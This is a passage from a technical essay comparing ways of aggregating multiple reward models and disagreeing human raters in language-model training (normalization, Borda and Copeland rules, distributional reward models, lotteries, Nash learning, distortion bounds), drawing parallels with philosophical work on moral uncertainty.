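Broad normalization leads to the better policy. The members have the same average variance across the two prompts, so they get the same scale. A 10-point preference then outweighs a 1-point preference on both prompts. Adding the raw scores would also work here, but only because the members' overall scales happen to match.

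GDPO's last step might seem to provide the missing comparison across prompts. After adding the normalized rewards, it subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation:

A_final = (A_j − mean_batch(A)) / (sd_batch(A) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. But within each group the normalized scores already average zero, so the batch mean is zero too, and the step only divides every advantage by the same number. In the example, the sums on prompt 1 are −0.42 for a, 1.83 for b and −1.41 for d. The batch standard deviation is 1.35, which turns them into −0.31, 1.35 and −1.04. Response b still wins by a wide margin. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows more generally that a different denominator at this stage multiplies all the advantages in the batch by one constant. By then the algorithm has already discarded the information that member A cared more on prompt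 1. Liu and colleagues include the step for another reason, which is to keep the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of their runs failed to converge.

The narrow result changes once the policy stops producing d. In a group that contains only a and b, the two members' normalized preferences are equal and opposite, so every advantage is zero. Training then stops pushing the policy towards the worse response, but doesn't reverse the earlier movement. Unless a KL penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point, it keeps what it learned while d was common.

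With three members, the same failure can occur even if no response is terrible. Suppose there are three prompts, each with two responses, a and b. On each prompt, a different member scores a above b by 10 points, and the other two score b above a by 1 point. Narrow normalization gives the three members equal weight on each prompt, so b wins two to one every time. If each member's lower-scored response counts as zero, always choosing b gives each member a total of 2 points, while always choosing a would give each member 10.

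### Plans that every theory ranks lower

Gustafsson uses a similar structure to argue against a family of rules for moral uncertainty. In his example, an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories. She is about to read a paper that will make one of them more credible, but she doesn't know which. Suppose the paper will raise her credence in the favoured theory to 60%. She will then choose between a partisan option, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both.

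With two options, narrow normalization only compares credences, so it recommends the partisan option whichever theory the paper supports. If theory 1 is true, the agent's credences imply a 60% chance that the paper will support it. According to theory 1, following these recommendations then has an expected value of 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4, whereas always choosing the compromise gives 4. The figures for theory 2 are the same. So without comparing values between the theories, the agent can be certain before she reads the paper that following the recommendations is worse, according to the true theory, than always choosing the compromise.

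The argument applies to My Favourite Theory and the Borda rule as well as to narrow range and variance normalization. Gustafsson adds a more complicated case, in which chance determines the stakes independently of the evidence, because it might seem odd that the agent's options depend on the paper's contents. With the same change in credence, the recommended plan is worth 5.3 and the alternative is worth 6 on both theories.

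A fixed exchange rate between the theories prevents this. Suppose one unit on theory 2 always counts as k units on theory 1. When the paper supports theory 1, the partisan option gains 1 on theory 1 and loses 3 on theory 2. The agent chooses it only if 0.6 is greater than 0.4 · 3k, so k must be below 0.5. When the paper supports theory 2, she chooses the partisan option only if k is above 2. No value of k leads her to choose the partisan option both times. Gustafsson concludes that MEC never recommends a plan that is worse on every theory if the exchange rates are fixed, even if they are arbitrary.

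Broad normalization escapes the argument if it is computed over a fixed set of options, because the rates are then fixed too. Suppose that on every prompt an ensemble chooses the response with the highest sum of c_i · r_i / S_i, where S_i is the fixed scale of member i. No other policy can then have a higher average sum. A policy that was better for every member would have a higher average sum, so no such policy exists.

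Gustafsson has other objections to broad normalization. Because total utilitarianism's values have no upper limit, their variance over all possible options is undefined. Weighting the options by the agent's original probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose, avoids this problem, but he finds it implausible that what she ought to do now depends on probabilities she had in the past. He also rejects normalizing over all the plans that were available at some starting point, because her choice would then depend on options she can no longer reach.

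These objections seem weaker against a developer. Training determines the responses to all prompts together, so it is reasonable for the stakes on one prompt to affect how much weight a member gets on another. The reference set is also a design decision that others can inspect and criticize, unlike an agent's original probabilities. The set is still somewhat arbitrary, and it has to stay fixed, because the proof no longer applies if the scales drift as the policy changes.

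The proof also assumes that each member has the same weight on every prompt. In the two-prompt example, suppose a developer gave member A 5% of the weight on prompt 1 and member B 5% on prompt 2. Both members would again have a total of 1, despite the broad scales. A developer may be justified in using such weights if a member's judgment is unreliable on certain prompts, since its scores are then poor evidence of what is at stake, but the weights are harder to justify if the members represent people.

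Broad normalization guarantees only that no other policy is better for every member. Suppose that response d never appears on prompt 2, and that member A scores it −110 on prompt 1. Member A's scale is then so much larger than member B's that b wins on both prompts, which gives member B 11 and member A 0. No other policy is better for both, but member A has lost the choice that mattered most to its score, for the same reason that the group with the stronger dislike of insults lost influence in the previous section.

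A developer who wants the faster learning that Ge, Liang and colleagues found can still keep the members' exchange rates fixed by dividing each member's scores by its broad scale, adding them, and only then applying GRPO's division to the total. This doesn't change which response has the highest total on each prompt, but small differences would still have too much effect under a KL penalty. With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation of their totals turns any gap between them into a gap of 2. If the responses start out equally likely and β = 1, training then makes the preferred one about 7.4 times as likely as the other, even if the members are almost indifferent. On prompts where the scores are noisy and close together, it is safer to leave out GRPO's division.

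## One reward model trained on raters who disagree

Fitting one reward model to pooled ratings combines the raters' preferences by a definite rule, even though developers never choose how to weigh one rater's preferences against another's. Under idealized conditions it is the Borda rule, which scores a response by how often raters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Some philosophers recommend the same rule for moral theories that only rank options, with no measure of how much better one option is than another.

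### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda rule

Take a single prompt, and let P(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer response a to response b. The developer draws responses for comparison from some distribution D, and the Borda score of a is the average of P(a, b) over responses b drawn from D. Suppose that the model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives the others, and that there are enough data to reveal every P(a, b). Training then minimizes the average, over pairs drawn from D, of

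−P(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the resulting scores rank responses by the Borda rule:

1. A small increase in r(a) changes the loss in proportion to the average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum this average is zero, so Borda(a) equals the average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).
2. Let f(t) be the average over b of σ(t − r(b)). Since σ is an increasing function, so is f, and step 1 becomes Borda(a) = f(r(a)).
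3. The function f is the same for every response. A response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The equation in step 1 goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF and shows that it also holds with a penalty on large scores. The proof doesn't assume that the raters themselves follow the Bradley–Terry model.

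In one of their examples, three responses have the following values for three groups of raters:

| Response | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If raters always choose the response they value more, 60% choose a over b, 60% choose a over c, and 90% choose b over c. Response a has the highest average value and wins a majority against both b and c. But if all pairs are equally common, b wins 65% of its comparisons and a wins only 60%, so the reward model ranks b first. With c's score set to 0, b scores about 1.17 and a about 1.03, so the model predicts that 54% of raters would choose b over a, but 60% actually choose a.

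### The philosophical case for Borda

Kant's ethics is a plausible example of a theory that only ranks options. Murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems senseless to ask which gap is larger. Neither MEC nor variance normalization can use such a theory. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) treats the problem as an election in which each theory has votes in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it.

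One of his cases concerns a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict him (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit him (C). Her credences are:

- 35% in a utilitarian theory that ranks the options A, B, C;
- 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks them B, C, A;
- 31% in a theory of duties, which ranks them C, B, A.

Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, although theories with a combined 65% of her credence rank that option last. Under the Borda rule, she should choose the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

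A retrial would also win a majority vote against each alternative. Voting theorists often favour Condorcet methods, which always choose such an option when there is one. MacAskill rejects these methods because all of them can respond perversely to new evidence. In his example, a military commander has four options and credence in five theories. One Condorcet method initially selects option D. When new arguments increase her credence in a theory that ranks D above B, the method switches to B. Under the Borda rule, becoming more confident in a theory never leads to an option that the theory ranks lower. A developer would want the same property, since recruiting more raters who share a group's opinions shouldn't produce a model that suits the group less.

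Other rules that award points for each position in a ranking share this property. MacAskill singles out Borda by adding the condition that all the options should tie if the agent's credence is evenly split on every pair of them. He concedes that someone might prefer a compromise option in such a case, but thinks that preference would be a kind of risk aversion that MEC also rejects.

### What a limited say protects, and what it loses

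Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. If a rater prefers a response to 80% of the alternatives, that rater contributes 0.8, however strong the preferences are. In the table, response a could be worth 1,000 to the first group instead of 10, and the Borda scores would stay the same. As with the sigmoid, a group with 1% of the raters can move any Borda score by at most one percentage point, which rules out fanaticism.

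That limit applies to the Borda scores, not the fitted scores. If every rater prefers a to b, training can make the gap between their fitted scores very large, and adding a few dissenters reduces it considerably. The dissenters don't change which response ranks higher, but under a KL penalty they affect how strongly the policy favours it.

The same limit means a minority's high stakes don't count in full. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose the information makes each of these users worse off by 1 unit and each of the remaining fifth better off by 20. Including it would produce an average gain of 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns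 to score responses higher without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Pooling causes less trouble when raters disagree through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if the variation around each response's average is independent and has the same distribution for every response. The grant example violates this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other content.

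Raters, unlike moral theories, can misreport their preferences. In the table, the 60% who want a could pretend to prefer c to b. Response b would then win only 35% of its comparisons on average, and a would come first. MacAskill can dismiss this familiar objection to Borda because he is aggregating theories, but a developer who pays anonymous raters can't dismiss it.

### Tarsney's objections

Tarsney argues that the Borda rule implicitly turns rankings into measurements. It counts each step in a ranking equally, so a lead of three places counts three times as much as a lead of one. If a theory doesn't define the size of the gaps between options, nothing justifies counting the steps equally.

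Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* defends the rule on almost the opposite ground. Arrow's theorem assumes that a group's choice between two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two. Maskin thinks this condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to the intensity of preferences. He shows that only Borda satisfies a relaxed version of it together with several standard conditions. Both defenses can be right, because reading intensity from ranks is a mistake if a theory has no intensities, but people do have them, and the number of alternatives that someone places between two responses is some evidence of how much they care. That evidence is crude, since the largest group in the table values a 7 units above b and b only 1 unit above c, yet Borda counts each gap as one step.

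Tarsney also objects that the result depends on how one divides up the options. MacAskill discusses a case in which Sophie can do nothing and let a runaway train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first and doing nothing last. The other 60% is in two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first. Under the Borda rule, she should flick the switch. But if she can flick it either left or right, and these count as two options, she should do nothing under the same rule.

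MacAskill's remedy is to measure each option's size, as he also does for variance. He doesn't commit to a particular measure. His candidates include the option's probability before any evidence and the length of its shortest description, but in practice he relies on an intuitive sense of how large an option is. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would stop the rule from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation.

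Tarsney's alternative is the McKelvey uncovered set. One option beats another if the agent has more credence in theories that prefer it than in theories that prefer the other. Option x covers option y if x beats y, x beats everything y beats, and everything that beats x also beats y. The agent may choose any option that no other option covers. In Sophie's case, doing nothing beats every alternative by 60% to 40%, so it is the only permitted choice however many ways there are to flick the switch. The uncovered set is a Condorcet method, but Tarsney argues that it mostly escapes MacAskill's objection to such methods.

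However, it often gives no guidance. In the previous section's three-theory example, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, so no option covers another. The agent may therefore choose any of them, whereas the Borda rule picks C.

### Near-duplicate responses

Sophie's problem is more serious in training, because language models produce many versions of the same answer. In the earlier example, b ranked narrowly above a. If the developer's sample contains a second version of a, which raters find about as good as the first, a and b tie. With a third version, a ranks above b. This happens because b usually loses to the extra versions of a, whereas a breaks even against them. The ranking changes because the sampling produced a more often, even though no rater's preferences changed.

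Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia and others proposed in 2025. An embedding represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. The weight w(y) of response y is the share of the space nearer to y than to any other candidate. The developer multiplies the loss for each pair of responses y and y′ by w(y) · w(y′) and adds a small penalty on large scores. Three versions of a then share roughly the weight that one version had, and b comes first again. Procaccia and others prove that adding a sufficiently close duplicate barely changes any score, provided that raters' preferences also change gradually across the space.

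This is a version of MacAskill's measure that a developer can compute, and Tarsney's doubt applies to it. The weights depend on which embedding the developer uses and where the boundaries of the space lie. An incoherent response in an otherwise empty region could get a large weight, so beating it would count for a lot. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) instead lets the weights of the comparison options depend on people's preferences. He wants to protect the Borda rule both from near-duplicates and from options that everyone considers worse than some other option. Distance in an embedding doesn't address the second problem.

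### Labels decided by majority vote

Halpern and colleagues note that when developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the Borda rule becomes Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win. In the table, a wins two votes, b wins one and c wins none, so the top response is now a, which happens to have the highest average value. The ranking in the Pell Grant example would stay the same because it already matched the majority's preference.

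Majority labels can remove a minority's preferences from the data. Suppose that, on a certain kind of prompt, 60% of raters always prefer a to b and 40% prefer b. A reward model fitted to all the individual choices has a gap of 0.41, and if the two responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the policy produces a 60% of the time. If each label is instead the majority vote of many raters, the label is always a. The data then look as if they came from the unwavering raters discussed earlier, and the gap can grow very large. At a gap of 5, the policy produces a more than 99% of the time.

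Copeland's rule is closer to Tarsney's proposal than Borda is. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, and anything that beats x also beats y. So x has a better record than y, which means the response with the best record is never covered. But Copeland's rule is still sensitive to duplicates because it counts wins. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all three tie, but adding a second copy of c gives b an extra win and puts it first. As a Condorcet method, Copeland's rule is also open to MacAskill's objection, so adding raters who share a group's opinions could make the outcome worse for that group.

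Pooled comparisons limit which other rules a developer can use. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position, only Borda and its rescaled versions can be computed solely from the share of raters who prefer one response to another in each pair. For example, a developer can't give one point to each rater's favourite response, because those shares don't show which response each rater likes best.

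### When every rater prefers the lower-scored response

If every rater prefers a to b, the Borda rule ranks a higher. Anyone who prefers b to some third response also prefers a to it, so a does at least as well as b against every alternative, and it wins the direct comparison with b. A real reward model may violate even this minimal condition, because it computes every response's score with the same parameters, so the scores can't be adjusted independently.

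A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that the score must be a fixed number of points per hundred words plus a fixed number per source cited, and that there are four responses:

| Response | Length in hundreds of words | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 20 |

All raters like sources a little. Seventy percent also like long responses, so they rank the four responses D, C, B, A. The other 30% like short responses and rank the four B, A, C, D. Everyone prefers B to A. But if all six pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit adds about 0.47 points per hundred words and subtracts about 0.04 points per source, so A scores higher than B.

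This happens because raters split 70 to 30 on length whether the difference is 100 words or 400. Any points for length that suit C's small lead over A give D too large a lead. The model can shrink D's lead by penalizing sources, since D has by far the most. The unanimous comparison between A and B counts against this penalty, but only weakly, because they differ by one source. Scores of the same form could have respected the raters' agreement by giving a few points for sources, but they would have predicted the contested comparisons less well.

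According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and others proved in 2024 that such cases exist for a broad family of training losses when scores are linear in fixed features, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure is possible but don't estimate how often it happens. A reward model built on a large language model is much more flexible than the model in this example, and training usually adjusts its features too. Still, a developer could check for the problem with little effort by looking at pairs on which all the raters agreed.

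### Making hidden disagreement visible

A pooled reward model's score gives no sign of whether raters agreed about a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues made an early attempt to recover this information with distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. One version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The predicted chance that a rater prefers a to b is then

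Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

The method works without knowing who made which comparison. A response that raters agree is mediocre should usually beat bad responses and lose to good ones. If a response wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad responses, the model can fit these results only by giving it a large spread of scores. The spread doesn't vanish with more data, unlike the disagreement between ensemble members that differ only by random seed.

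The main experiment used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. At first, the reward models could predict from the prompt which standard the raters had used. To hide the standard, Siththaranjan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. A low value indicates that something outside the data is affecting the judgments.

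| Training data | r², normal distribution | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions thus detected the mixture. The levels are harder to interpret, since the two versions give very different values for the same data.

They also tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In each pair, one response complied and the other was safe. A cautious variant scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

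| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ten-score version with caution roughly halved the ordinary model's rate of harmful preferences. The normal-distribution version improved less, from 25.1% to 20.3%, which could be chance with only 187 pairs. When scored by the mean, both versions did somewhat worse than the ordinary model, so modelling the distribution didn't help by itself. The relabelling made the conflict sharper than in the original data, and nobody trained a policy against these scores.

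Using the bottom 1% point is another form of pessimistic scoring, with the same strengths and weaknesses. It works well when helpfulness conflicts with safety and the low scores come from judgments of harm. If the spread comes from differences in taste, the method favours bland responses that nobody dislikes. A large spread can also mean that a response is hard to judge, and the method doesn't distinguish this from a conflict of values.

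Later methods try to recover the conflicting views. Some fit a reward model to each group of raters, as max-min training does. In 2025, Halpern and others proposed fitting a small ensemble without grouping the raters first. The members' weighted votes on each pair should match the observed shares, so if 60% of raters prefer a to b, members with about 60% of the weight should too. In the example with responses a, b and c, three members with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would match the shares exactly and show the conflict that the pooled model had hidden.

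But different ensembles can match the same shares. In the earlier example of two populations that split 50–50 on every pair, two members with opposite rankings fit the data as well as six members, one for each possible ranking. So an ensemble that matches the shares is only one possible account of who disagrees with whom. To find out which account is true, a developer has to collect more than one comparison from each person and record which comparisons came from the same person.

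## Lotteries, bargaining and following a single member

A developer with several reward models can have the policy follow one of them, follow a different one for each user, or draw one at random for each response, instead of adding their scores. The policy can also aim for the outcome of a hypothetical negotiation between the models. These designs need no common unit, and most of them closely resemble proposals for handling moral uncertainty.

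### Following the highest-weighted member

Under My Favourite Theory, a developer would train only against the ensemble member with the largest weight. The scales of the other members' scores then don't matter, but the rule also ignores how much better or worse an option is by those scores. In the earlier choice between a partisan option and a compromise, the rule selects the partisan option, which gains one unit on the favoured theory and loses three on the other.

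Gustafsson replies that this objection already assumes a common unit, since otherwise nobody can say that three units on one theory outweigh one unit on the other. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, counted it as an advantage that the rule gives consistent choices over time without any such comparison. (Gustafsson now rejects the rule because it can lead to plans that every theory ranks lower.)

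The reply helps a developer less. Members that differ only by random seed share a unit, and using only one of five gives up the benefit of averaging their errors. When members represent groups, the developer may not know the exchange rate but can often tell that a group facing serious harm has more at stake than a group with mild preferences about style. Following one member makes most sense when the developer knows it is much more accurate than the rest. In the experiment on medical conversations, for instance, training against the better of two AI judges worked better than against their average.

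A related rule, My Favourite Option, picks the option that is most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord compare the two rules using the case of Kira, who is ordering dinner and divides her credence among four views:

| Is the dish permissible? | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Vertebrates count too (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Pork is forbidden (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
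| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

My Favourite Theory recommends the pork pie and My Favourite Option the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think MEC would probably favour the curry, because Kira's enjoyment of her meal matters little compared with how wrong the alternatives are according to the other views. An ensemble that returns the response ranked first by the largest total weight of members works like My Favourite Option. It is less sensitive than My Favourite Theory to how the developer divides up the members, but it also ignores stakes entirely.

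### A different member for each user

Personalization lets each user have their own favourite member. Gârbacea argues that this improves the service for people with minority preferences without making it worse for anyone else. She cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. A developer can store a numerical profile of each user, train a small add-on to the model for each one, or put the user's stated preferences in the prompt. Few users supply enough data to fit a whole reward model, but according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, a handful of choices can be enough to estimate a user's mixture of shared reward functions.

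Following only the user's reward model largely removes the need to combine members when the choice is about tone, length or technical depth. The conflict returns when a response affects someone other than the user. Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out. The landlord's reward model may give an intimidating letter a high score, while the tenant's reward model is not used. Readers of a misleading article that someone else requested are also left out.

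Gârbacea also acknowledges risks to users, including manipulation and filter bubbles. Her universal safety limits could protect the tenant too. But landlords and tenants may disagree about when a firm letter becomes a threat, so whoever sets the limit still has to combine their views.

### Drawing a member at random

Another option is to train one policy per member and, for each response, use member i's policy with probability c_i. Each member's influence then equals its weight, and an extreme score cannot increase it, so a very low score no longer acts as a veto. In the earlier example, where one of five members gave a very low score to response a, this method produces response a about 70% of the time, compared with 8% after training on the mean score.

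The main danger of a lottery is that a member with 1% of the weight produces 1% of the outputs, even if every other member gives them very low scores. At a million responses a day, that is 10,000 responses. A user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching that member at least once. The developer could reject any response that falls below a common safety threshold, but that would require a single rule for the threshold across all members.

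Random choice also misses compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider three options with these values:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

If the two theories have equal credence, following one at random has an expected value of 0.5 under each, so both rank it below choosing B. A random draw never selects B, because B is neither theory's first choice.

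How much a lottery's randomness matters depends on how often the choice recurs. A model that answers thousands of requests for poems can divide its outputs much as the philanthropists described by Kaczmarek and colleagues divide their donations, and readers may welcome the variety. But a person who asks one question about a medicine is only gambling on which answer they get.

### Ensembles that match the raters' votes

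Drawing a member at random can represent the raters only as well as the members do. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if its members' weighted votes match the annotators' vote shares on every pair of responses. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares. If 60% of annotators prefer a response and members with 50% of the weight do, the squared difference for that pair is 0.01.

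They prove that the number of members needed for an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so they build one step by step:

1. They train a first reward model on the annotators' vote shares instead of on majority labels.
2. They subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the vote share for each pair, and train the next model on the difference. If 60% preferred a and the first model prefers a, the difference is −0.4, which pushes the second model towards the other response.
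3. They refit all the weights and repeat.

They trained eight reward models in this way on each of four datasets, all starting from the same version of Llama-3-8B. Three of the datasets contained human votes, and the fourth and largest used scores from other models. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four members already had a lower error than any single model could achieve by casting one undivided vote on each pair. The gains tapered off at about six members.

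That benchmark is easy to beat, since on a 60–40 split a single undivided vote has an error of at least 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% exactly. The ensemble's real advantage is that each member represents a definite view and can be used to train a separate policy. As a proxy for training those policies, Halpern and colleagues used the members to rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though less on the Reddit summaries than on the other datasets.

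An ensemble could match annotators' votes and still include a member that makes extreme judgments, and a random draw would sometimes select that member. Halpern and colleagues prove that in a perfectly calibrated ensemble, members that disagree with annotators more than k times as often as the best possible model have a total weight of at most 1/(k − 1). This bound is useful only when annotators mostly agree. On one of the datasets, the average majority was 63%, so even the best possible model disagrees with a random annotator about 37% of the time. No member can disagree more than about 2.7 times as often, and at k = 2.5 the bound is still two thirds of the total weight.

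Calibration on pairs doesn't determine the outputs either. The previous section described two ensembles that fit the same 50–50 votes. In a random draw, the two-member ensemble never produces response b, because both members rank it second, while the six-member ensemble produces it a third of the time.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another kind of lottery uses comparisons between responses instead of drawing a member. The earlier three-theory cycle can be treated as an ensemble in which the members that rank A, B and C first have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. By weight, B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 60 to 40. Whichever response the policy settles on, a majority prefers another.

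A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the responses that wins at least as often as it loses against every other distribution. In each contest, one response is drawn from each distribution, and a randomly chosen rater picks the better one. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965. Here the maximal lottery gives A 40%, B 20% and C 40%. Against a distribution that always gives A, for instance, it draws B a fifth of the time, and B beats A by 40 points. It draws C two fifths of the time, and C loses to A by 20 points, so the gain and loss cancel.

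| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of a member | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Maximal lottery | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Borda rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A maximal lottery doesn't give minorities a proportional share. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it, even if the majority is only 51%. In the Pell Grant example, it would always leave the information out, as 80% of users prefer. The lottery randomizes only when majorities conflict. It handles exact duplicates better than the Borda rule, since extra copies of a response share its probability. But Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that near-duplicates can still change the result, however close they are.

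*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same game to language models. In place of a reward model, the developer trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle, which a single score per response can't. The policy then learns by competing against other policies. With a KL penalty, its payoff against an opponent π′ is

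P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_base),

and training aims for the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. In one version of the algorithm, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the initial one. The paper reports training several language models this way and comparing them with an RLHF baseline, with the model PaLM 2 Large as judge, and calls the approach promising. An ensemble could replace the preference model if the developer added up the weights of the members that score the first response higher. Only each member's ranking would then matter.

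### How much welfare each method can lose

Pairwise choices don't reveal which response gives raters the highest average utility, but some methods limit the resulting loss better than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They assume that each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater chooses a over b with probability σ(η · (u(a) − u(b))), where the consistency η is the same for all raters.

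Under these assumptions, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

D = (η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)).

The proof is short. Let s_0 = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, and let s_1 = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η be its average slope between 0 and η. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η · (u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η · (s_0 · u − s_1 · v).

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over raters and responses therefore shows that s_0 times the Nash policy's average utility is at least s_1 times the best policy's. The ratio between the two utilities is then at most s_0/s_1, which equals D. For the Borda rule, and so for an idealized pooled reward model without a KL penalty, the proof uses the inequality twice and the bound is D²:

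| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Bound for Nash learning | Bound for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

No method can guarantee less than D from one comparison per rater. Suppose η = 4.6, 19% of raters value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 81% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data don't distinguish a from the other responses, even though its average utility is about 0.19 and theirs is 0.08 each.

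A pooled reward model can do far worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose η = 10 and one rater in 2,000 values b at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve c, the model ranks b above a, because b wins 0.055% of its comparisons with c and a wins only 0.037%. This ranking does no harm if the policy can produce c. But if the base policy almost never produces c and the limit prevents much change, training moves the policy towards b, although a's average utility is 200 times as high. Nash learning compares the responses the policy can produce under the limit, where a beats b 73% of the time, and keeps the bound D.

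This example depends on comparison data that are very different from the base policy's responses. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how badly a pooled model can perform when the comparisons come from the base policy, which is closer to common practice.

The bounds also rely on assumptions that the members' scores don't support. A shared η means that raters choose equally consistently when they care equally about the difference between two responses, and the limits of 0 and 1 rule out anyone with a hundred times as much at stake as others. A ratio of utilities also requires a meaningful zero. The usual alternative is to treat raters and responses as points in space and assume that people prefer responses closer to them. Under that assumption, a maximal lottery's average distance is at most 3 times the smallest possible, according to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*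 (2026). *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that even the worst response the lottery might draw has an average distance below 8.124 times the smallest possible. But as Gölz and colleagues point out, the assumption implies that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must like y too, which is often false.

Particular groups can also lose out when average utility rises. In the coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues, Nash learning, which ignored groups, raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. As a result, it served the worst-off group less well than choosing coffees uniformly at random, with a distortion of 1.28 compared with 1.12. Their groupwise method achieves the bound D for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a second test, a language model playing various personas rated six answers to the question of why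 the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the groupwise method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random answers, some of which were false.

### What a moral parliament trades

Bostrom (2009) offered the parliament of moral theories as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord specify how it might vote. Before each vote, delegates can trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree on a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This protects minorities, since a theory with 20% of the delegates can always bargain with votes that would change an option's chance of winning.

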